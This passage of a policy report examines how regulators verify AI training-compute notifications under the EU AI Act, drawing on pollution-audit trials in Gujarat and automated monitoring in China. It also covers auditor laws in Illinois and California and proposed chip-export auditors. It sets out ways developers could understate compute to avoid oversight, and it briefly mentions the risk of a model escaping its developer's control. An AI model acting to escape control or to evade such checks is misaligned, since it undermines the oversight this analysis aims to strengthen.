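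BIS could still have compared a company's reports of its computing clusters with its reports of training runs. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, a cluster at the reporting threshold can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If its owner reported no large training run, BIS would have had good reason to ask how the cluster had been used. The owner might have had an innocent explanation, such as serving customers, and BIS could have asked for the logs.

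President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. No federal duty to report training compute appears to have replaced it, although some states have their own rules for large developers, including audit requirements. The monthly reports under the November rule cover chip shipments, not training runs. BIS presumably still has the answers to its 2024 survey, but the law generally forbids it to publish them.

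### What a developer must tell the AI Office

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises their developers. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, has capabilities that create "systemic risk". Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

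The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should notify it about their training compute. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its training compute.

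The notification must include the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the developer estimated it. The Commission's list of required contents does not include logs, invoices or meter readings. The estimate should be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, could have used almost 1.3 × 10^25 and still be within that margin. An error of this size would not change whether a model several times over the threshold exceeds it.

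A developer may argue in its notification that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence and meet its obligations while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't justify an exemption. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Two estimates of the same training run

The Commission accepts any sound method and describes two. The first starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips (N), the number of seconds they ran (L), each chip's peak speed (H) and the average share of that peak it achieved, called utilisation (U):

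C = N × L × H × U

The second starts from the model. In a dense language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, which is a word or part of one. For such a model the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which makes six in all.

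Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation is 40%. The first method gives 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The results differ by about 4%, and both are far above the threshold.

If the developer claimed a utilisation of only 6%, the hardware estimate would fall to 9.3 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The developer would then have to change its account of the model too, because at that rate the chips could have processed only about 3.1 trillion tokens. It would also have to explain why it spent about $86 million, at $2 per chip-hour, on work that would have cost $13 million at 40% utilisation.

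A false description of the model can have the same effect. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token uses only some of the parameters, and P should count only those. If the developer falsely said that its model used 50 billion parameters per token, the second method would give 6.0 × 10^24. The hardware estimate would then be ten times higher, and the AI Office could investigate the discrepancy.

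Honest estimates can also differ. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the developer has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in. Developers also sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, which can add up to a third to the chips' work, but the Commission does not count the repeated calculations. A 30% gap may therefore have an ordinary technical cause, but a tenfold gap would be hard to explain.

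### Records that could confirm the inputs

Since a developer could invent numbers that agree, the AI Office needs records of at least some inputs from somebody else.

| Input | Records that could confirm it | Who else may hold a copy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Purchase and delivery records, cloud invoices | Chip seller, server builder, cloud provider | The developer may also have rented chips elsewhere |
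| Length of the run | Cluster logs, cloud invoices | Cloud provider | A developer with its own data centre controls the logs |
| Peak speed | Data sheet | Manufacturer | It depends on the number format |
| Utilisation | Cluster logs, power readings | Cloud provider, electricity company | Busy chips may be working inefficiently |
| Parameters | The model's weights | Anyone, if the developer has published them | Not all parameters may be active |
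| Tokens | Training logs and settings | Usually nobody | The model may see the same data many times |

A developer that reported only the size of its data set could mislead a checker if the model trained on the data more than once. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as 10 trillion tokens. Reporting only the 61 billion would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

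Electricity records are good evidence that a large cluster was running. The 20,000 chips in the example would draw about 25 megawatts. The records are less useful for estimating utilisation, because chips can use a lot of power while doing little that counts as training.

A better test of utilisation would be to repeat part of the run. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so the AI Office could have the developer restart from one of these on the same machines and measure its speed. At 40% utilisation, the model in the example would process about 2.6 million tokens a second, and at 6% about 400,000. Ten minutes on all 20,000 chips would cost less than $7,000 at $2 per chip-hour, though setting up the test would cost more. A developer could deliberately slow the machines down, so its engineers would have to explain why they had accepted such a poor speed for 90 days.

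The AI Office may have difficulty obtaining records from outside companies, such as electricity suppliers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the Commission's power to demand information as covering developers of general-purpose models. That would exclude electricity suppliers, and many of the relevant data centres are in the United States. The Office would probably have to ask the developer for its electricity bills, then ask the supplier to confirm them voluntarily.

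### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and shared models

A developer has to add the compute used in later training to the original total. A model initially trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its developer uses another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it, even after release. A checker who looks only at the main training run will miss the additional compute.

If another company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as the developer of a new model once the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the 6.0 × 10^25 model, the limit would be 2.0 × 10^25. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, its limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is six times lower in this example. The Commission does not explain what happens when several companies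 modify a model in turn, each staying just below a third.

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produces for training. The developer must count the compute used to generate this data, including any data it discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. Suppose a developer uses a dense 500-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this step alone uses about 10^25 FLOP. In the logs, generating synthetic data may look much like answering customers' questions, which does not count.

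When a developer uses an older model to teach a new one, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the older model doesn't count toward the new model's total. A company can therefore give a model below the threshold some of the abilities of one trained with far more compute. The developer does have to count the earlier training if it reuses the older model's weights directly.

Splitting a run between sites makes it harder to detect, although the total stays the same because the developer adds the results for each site. If the developer in the example divided its chips equally among seven cloud providers, each provider would have records of only 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Office would need a full list of sites, and the chip sellers' delivery records could help it find any missing ones. The American cluster threshold was easier to avoid because it applied to machines with fast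 links between them, so two separate clusters could each stay below it.

Companies that develop a model together can create a similar problem. If three companies each train a model with 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and then merge the weights, the result counts as 1.2 × 10^25, although each company's records correctly show a figure below the threshold. When a group of organisations has a model developed, the Commission usually holds the group's coordinator responsible, but it decides case by case. The coordinator should get its partners' figures and supporting records in writing before the merger, because the partners may have little reason to supply them later.

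### Powers and staff in Brussels

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order developers to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that it can also interview company staff during investigations. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

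These fines deter large companies much more than small ones. Suppose hiding a model saves a developer €10 million in compliance costs. If its turnover is €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, and by the deterrence formula a 2% chance of detection is enough to make hiding the model unprofitable. If its turnover is €100 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, and the chance of detection has to exceed 40%. Small companies can reach the threshold, because 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber big fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). That would weaken the deterrent further.

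Reported staff numbers for this work vary with which part of the AI Office the source counts. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that a Commission official gave a total of 145 staff in six teams, while a researcher, Touzet, said that only about 35 worked on enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives 37, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) gives 38. AsiaOne describes the 38 as additional staff, but the numbers are so close that they probably all refer to the same unit.

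That unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025 and had trouble hiring, tportal reports. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The press reports do not show how many of the other staff are engineers who could read a cluster log. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

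Outside experts make up for some of the shortage. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can formally alert the Commission to a model it considers dangerous, and the Commission can then impose the systemic-risk duties regardless of how much compute the developer reported. The panel's role is advisory, so the AI Office must still investigate. The Commission has also acknowledged that outside firms that evaluate models may use inconsistent methods at first.

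Employees are another source of evidence. An engineer who sees a false utilisation figure can report it anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool and answer follow-up questions there, according to Help Net Security. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also file complaints about that developer, but they are less likely than employees to know how much compute was used to train it.

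### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives it as 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office. He also says that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

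According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The evaluation unit has about one employee for each of these companies.

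Neither set seems to have focused on training compute. The AI Office may have checked notifications in its private talks with developers, which the European Commission calls its first tool of choice. The Office has not announced rejecting a compute estimate or fining anyone for failing to notify, but the powers took effect only four months ago, so this is little evidence of whether it checks notifications.

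The Commission is also building secure facilities for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In May it still relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered it a model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about another model had not led to access. The Commission can now demand access. Testing cannot reveal how much compute a developer used, but a model that performs far better than others of its declared size would give the AI Office a reason to ask for the logs.

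### Whether compute is a useful measure of risk

One objection to this work is that training compute does not measure danger. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities and gives the example of a system trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. BIS planned to survey models trained mainly on biological sequences starting at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, evidently because a small model of that kind might also be dangerous.

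The proxy also gets worse as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could match the 6.0 × 10^25 model three years later with 7.5 × 10^24, without having to notify anyone. Distillation has a similar effect. Some models also perform better when they use more compute on each answer, and the training total does not include that compute.

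The main argument for using compute is that a regulator can learn it before the model exists. Tests of the model's abilities are better evidence of risk, but they can't be run until there is a model to test, and by then the developer may be in a hurry to release it. A compute estimate gives the AI Office time to decide which developers to question and what tests to prepare. Chip sellers and cloud providers also have records of the computing power, whereas a developer may have run its private tests with no outsider present.

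That is a good reason to use compute to decide whom to examine first, but not to examine no one else. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable. It has to find out about such models without a notification, probably from the Scientific Panel, a whistleblower or its own tests. It can also change the threshold as technology improves.

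## Pollution control in India and China: trials of auditors, inspections and automatic monitors

Pollution control provides much stronger evidence than export control about which checks change companies' behavior. A second team can sample the same chimney or drain to see whether the first report was true. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists working with the regulator randomly assigned factories to a new auditing system and to extra inspections. In China, researchers used the dates when cities automated their air monitoring to estimate how much officials had been understating pollution.

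### Auditors chosen and paid by the factory

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought inspections were failing, ordered plants with high pollution potential to have an outside audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the air and waste water, and sends the results to the plant and the Board.

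The scheme has strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams must have technical qualifications and renew their certificate every two years. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm must leave a client after three years. The Board can strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, for an audit. The visits and laboratory work for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The Board expected the reports to be wrong and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

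To find out how inaccurate the auditors' reports were, the researchers paid independent engineering colleges to do back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. For dust from boiler chimneys, the plants' auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

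If the plants had been cleaning up only as much as the law demands, the colleges' readings should also have clustered just below the limit, but they did not. The auditors seem to have invented results that looked legal without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed a plant was within the limit.

### Changing who hires the auditor

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The old system stayed in place at 240 plants, and the other 233 had a new one. Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough for proper sampling and a modest profit. The colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges held a different class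 of audit licence, so they did not compete with the auditors for these clients.

In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, which the researchers measured by comparing each auditor's readings with the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked plants under both systems. The figures below cover eight air and water pollutants.

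| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, but some misreporting remained. For dust, the auditors put 39% of readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

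Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at their other plants. That is good evidence that the change came from the firms' incentives, and not from better auditors choosing to join the new system. The estimate is less certain when the researchers compare these firms only on readings that the colleges repeated, because there are far fewer of those readings.

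A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and air pollution hardly changed. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

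The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and many of them remained over the limit. This fits the way the Board punishes violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found a reading of up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when the reading was above ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters the most reason to clean up.

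Under the new system, as under the old, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. Very dirty plants seem to have been especially likely not to file under the old system.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. According to the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, the regulator later issued new guidelines based on the project. Two years of results may not show how well such a system lasts, since the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

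### Which part of the package worked

Every plant in the new system got an assigned auditor, central payment and back-checks, so the trial measures their combined effect. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

Pay for accuracy began a year after the rest of the reform, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But the plants were not randomly assigned to this part of the reform, so something else could have caused the jump. The researchers had also just applied the pay formula to each auditor's first-year results to show how it worked. Learning that the researchers were measuring their accuracy may have changed the auditors' behaviour as much as the money did.

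The evidence on back-checks is even weaker. When the colleges began checking plants in the old system, auditors whose clients had recently received a visit became more accurate in that system. The researchers call this result tentative. The trial did not isolate the effect of random assignment or of the higher fee.

The parts of the Gujarat reform probably work only in combination. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent them. If back-checks were rare and plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory work would have a reason to skip it. A government that adopts only the cheapest part can't assume it will get the same result.

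If each report has a one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies one report has an 80% chance of avoiding a back-check on it, while one who falsifies all 15 has only about a 3.5% chance of avoiding every back-check. Randomly checking 20% of reports is therefore a good way to expose habitual liars but a poor way to expose a single bribe. An agency worried about one very valuable false report would have to check a larger share of the most important reports.

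### Twice as many inspections

The same economists ran a concurrent trial in Gujarat to test the Board's own inspections. It included 960 plants, about half of which were also in the auditor trial. From August 2009, 480 of the plants were due for extra inspections by an engineer and a scientist from the Board. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, each of these plants was certain to have a visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three visits a year on average.

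This more than doubled the number of inspections compared with the other 480 plants, but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly. According to Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), 61.4% of readings were within the limit at plants with neither reform. The extra inspections raised this share by 3.7 percentage points, a result that was only weakly significant, and hardly changed average pollution.

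The extra visits had no measurable effect on the share of readings below twice, five times or ten times the limit. Some plants slightly over the limit may therefore have cut their pollution enough to comply, while the worst polluters continued as before. In the auditor trial, by contrast, most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants.

The 2018 study's main explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. The trial required the Board to allocate them at random, and they found fewer extreme violators than the visits the Board chose itself. At plants with neither reform, only about 7% of readings were more than five times the limit, and 2.5% were more than ten times. Because the Board reserves its harshest penalties for such cases, most of the extra visits could not lead to severe penalties. In terms of the deterrence formula, the chance of an inspection had gone up, but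 the fine a typical plant could expect was still too small to deter it.

Another possible explanation is that officials ignored the extra reports because they came from an experiment. To guard against this, the officials who decide on penalties were not told which group a report came from. Duflo and colleagues also compared how officials responded to similar findings in the two groups and found no significant difference.

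An inspection was only the start of a long process. In one case from the Board's files, inspectors visited a plant in September 2008 and the Board ordered it to close in January 2009. The plant installed equipment that month. Inspectors returned twice, the Board ordered another closure in May, the plant changed its production process, and the Board lifted the order in June. If the Board had stopped after the first visit, the plant would probably have had little reason to spend money on the equipment. The Board also sent some plants a letter restating their legal duties, but it had no significant effect.

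About 18% of the plants did not complete the final survey, mostly because they had closed. The share was similar in both groups, so the missing plants are unlikely to explain the weak result.

### What the inspectors knew

When the Board chose which plants to inspect, it focused on those it expected to be the dirtiest. These might get ten visits a year, while half of all plants got less than one. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) estimates that inspections chosen by the Board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

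That estimate comes from a model, because the trial randomised extra visits but left the Board free to choose where to make its usual visits. The researchers used the trial and the Board's records to estimate how plants responded to inspections and penalties, then simulated other ways of allocating visits. The factor of three is therefore less certain than the finding that the extra visits achieved little.

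The researchers' final survey gives more direct evidence that the inspectors chose well. It measured pollution at each plant, and the researchers did not share the readings with the Board. Over the next year, plants in the comparison group that polluted at more than five times the limit still had about 0.67 more inspections than plants within it, after adjusting for the type of plant and the Board's own recent readings. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that experienced inspectors know things that are not in the database, perhaps from neighbours' complaints or from what they saw on earlier visits.

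The Board still had poor information about pollution, according to the researchers, who conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. They also simulated how a regulator should use a fixed number of visits. If it can observe little about how much each plant pollutes, it should concentrate on the few it suspects most. With better information, it should spread its visits more widely, because it can then identify moderately dirty plants that would be cheap to clean up.

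Random inspections have worked better elsewhere. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* found that inspections assigned at random by OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, reduced serious injuries and illnesses by an average of 9% over the next five years. The researchers then used machine learning to predict where inspections would help most, and estimated that better targeting could prevent 66% more injuries at the inspected workplaces for the same cost. They could make that estimate because some of the original inspections had been random.

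BIS could learn from a few random checks in the same way, though the Gujarat results suggest keeping their share small. If BIS's specialists are good at spotting diversion, extra checks they choose could achieve much more than Gujarat's random ones did, so those results do not show that the planned new export control officers would be wasted. But the specialists did not record why they chose past shipments, so nobody can tell how good they are.

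### Automatic stations in China

A regulator that suspects a report is false can send another inspector or stop relying on the person who writes the report. China's government suspected that local officials were tampering with air-quality data, and it automated the monitoring as part of its "war on pollution".

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares the dust levels reported just before and just after cities automated their monitoring, which they did on different days. The amount of dust in the air has no reason to change suddenly on the day of the switch, so a jump in the reported figure suggests that the earlier reports were too low. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and the researchers carried out 654 of them.

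Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of cities, and in 33 of them the increase was statistically significant. Underreporting therefore seems to have been widespread, rather than the work of a few dishonest officials.

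The working-paper version of *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* reports that underreporting was greater in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. Officials in polluted cities had more reason to underreport. A jump could also occur if the new instruments gave higher readings than the old ones, but that would not easily explain the link with income.

Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after monitoring was automated, and such searches are a good predictor of purchases. People had apparently been taking fewer precautions because the earlier official readings were too low.

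These results are about honest reporting and how people reacted to it. They are not evidence that automation made the air cleaner, because a city can report its pollution accurately and keep polluting. In Gujarat, more accurate audits reduced emissions mainly at plants that already faced heavy penalties, so automatic monitors may also need penalties to reduce emissions.

A trial could separate the effect of the monitor from the effect of the penalty. The regulator would fit every factory with the same continuous monitor, then randomly assign factories different penalties for high readings. Any difference in emissions between the groups would come from the penalty. To measure the monitor's own effect, the regulator would also need a group of factories without one, and a separate way to measure their emissions. *The Solvable Challenge of Air Pollution in India* (Greenstone, Harish and colleagues,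 2018) recommends this kind of testing before a government adopts a new rule everywhere. It also recommends more reliable public data and rules that take account of companies' incentives.

### Applying the results to chips

How far the pollution results apply to AI companies depends on what the checker is trying to establish. Factories stay where they are, and a second team can usually repeat a pollution measurement. But a company can move chips out of a building overnight, and a customer's use of a cloud service leaves nothing for an inspector to see.

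| What the first checker reported | Can someone repeat the check? | Innocent reason for a different result | What a useful back-check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution from a factory | Yes, within days | Emissions vary | An unannounced visit and the same method |
| A chip's performance | Yes, on the same chip | Measurement error | A sealed sample and a second laboratory |
| Chips at an address | Only soon afterwards | The owner moved them lawfully | A visit within hours, or a signed record of the chips seen |
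| A customer's use of cloud computing | Only from saved records | The provider kept incomplete logs | Copies of the logs from that time, and bills from other companies |

The finding about who hires the auditor should apply best to chip exports, because it depends more on the auditor's interests than on what the auditor measures. Under the H200 rule, the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. BIS could instead assign laboratories at random from an approved list, have exporters pay a fixed fee into a fund, and send one sealed sample in five to a second laboratory. BIS expected about 100 applications a year, so if each led to a single shipment, it would need about 20 repeat tests a year. At $30,000 a chip, an order of 4,000 is worth $120 million, so even a $100,000 test would add less than 0.1% to the cost of the order.

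The improvement would probably be smaller than in Gujarat, since Nvidia has little to gain from a false statement about a well-known chip. Random assignment also works less well with few testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but if only three laboratories could do the work, an exporter could try to stay on good terms with all of them. The Gujarat design would be more valuable for audits of buyers and data centres, where an honest answer can lose the seller a large order.

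A back-check tests the auditor, but it may not expose a company that deceives both the auditor and the back-checker. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution-control equipment just for that day, so even an honest auditor would record a clean plant. Replica servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case could also fool an honest auditor and an honest back-checker. If the back-checker found replicas, BIS would still have to work out whether the auditor had lied or been careless, or whether the buyer had swapped the servers after the audit.

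The advantage of experienced inspectors is harder to transfer to chip exports, because Gujarat's Board could watch the same factories for years, while a chip reseller may be only a few months old. BIS has shipping records and intelligence that the Board lacked, but these may be out of date by the time an officer visits. Well-chosen checks would probably catch more diversion than random ones, but the factor of three from Gujarat is not a sound basis for a budget request.

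Automation helps most when the party with a stake in the readings does not control the device. China automated its air monitoring stations for this reason, and anyone with a sensor could also measure the air outside. A location signal from a chip could provide a similar check if the chip's owner cannot fake it. A cloud provider's usage log is also automatic, but the provider runs the software that writes it.

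The finding that accurate reports need penalties behind them applies whether or not the goods can move. BIS opened no investigation after seven of its 38 unfavourable Russia-related checks. Assigning the auditors and retesting their work would have given BIS better evidence in those seven cases, but it would still have had to act on that evidence.

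## Accredited auditors for AI developers and chip exporters

A court in Gujarat turned to outside auditors because it thought the state's own inspections were failing. Some American states now want outside auditors to check AI developers, and two researchers want BIS to use them for chip exports. No system for accrediting export auditors existed when Avellar and Grunewald published their study of verification methods in 2026.

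### What Illinois will audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer could avoid the audit by understating its compute to stay below the threshold.

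From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the part of the Act on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover, but the developer sets its own danger thresholds, so it can pass the audit by following a weak framework. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

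The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted copies of documents the developer has published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read this material at the developer's premises and may forbid copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets and security, but they would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

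The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Act, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. The Act does not expressly ban the auditor's individual staff members from owning shares in the developer, though the auditor must disclose their conflicts of interest in the report.

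The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. Another part of the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some.

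A bad report has no automatic consequence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can bring a case. The Senate's version of the bill, also published by the Illinois General Assembly, set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent, though the developer initially decides what to black out. The bill set penalties for developers but none for an auditor that writes a false report.

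### California's designated and registered auditors

California approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a form of accreditation. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Auditors will apply with evidence of their qualifications and a description of the tests they plan to use. The agency must consider each auditor's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending auditors, for reasons such as misrepresentations in an audit report or poor cybersecurity.

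Developers do not have to hire a designated auditor. One might do so anyway because, if it is sued over harm caused by its model, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The auditor's yearly report to the state covers its methods and funding but need not include its findings on each client, so a developer could try several auditors and use only the most favourable result. If three auditors each had an even chance of passing a borderline system and judged it independently, the chance that at least one would pass it is 88%.

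The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration is weaker than accreditation because it identifies auditors without testing their competence. But the state can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the register and refer cases to the attorney general. Accountants are exempt from some of the duties under certain conditions, and their own licensing board investigates them.

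AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client during the audit. Earlier versions also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that restriction. The restriction would have been useful, since patent examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them.

Illinois audits could begin before any auditor is designated in California, and the register may not open until a year later. Illinois does not require auditors to be accredited. The Act requires only "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety.

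Advocates pushed for audit requirements in New York's RAISE Act and an earlier Californian law, but neither law kept them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 has a clause on outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to force a company to hire one.

State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presents it as California taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to act (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). An organisation called Fathom sponsored the bill, according to ISE's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

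The working groups that advise on SB 813's standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Engineers know which tests are practical, but their employers benefit from easy ones. Their presence is not evidence of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. A draft standard that the agency weakened at the companies' request without a good technical reason would be better evidence, so it would help if the agency published the drafts and comments.

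### Export auditors, step by step

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Onni Aarne and Grunewald (March 2026), proposes that private firms inspect chips after export. The plan resembles the one in Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets*, in which a government licenses private regulators and requires companies to buy their services.

BIS would first accredit the auditors, which could be accounting firms, product-testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, manufacturers or new firms. Each auditor would then write a plan for detecting diversion, which BIS would approve or reject. The importer would hire one of the accredited auditors, which would visit data centres at random, compare the number of servers with the number expected and inspect a few of the servers closely. The auditor would report any evidence of a violation to BIS. BIS could penalise an auditor that did not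 carry out its plan.

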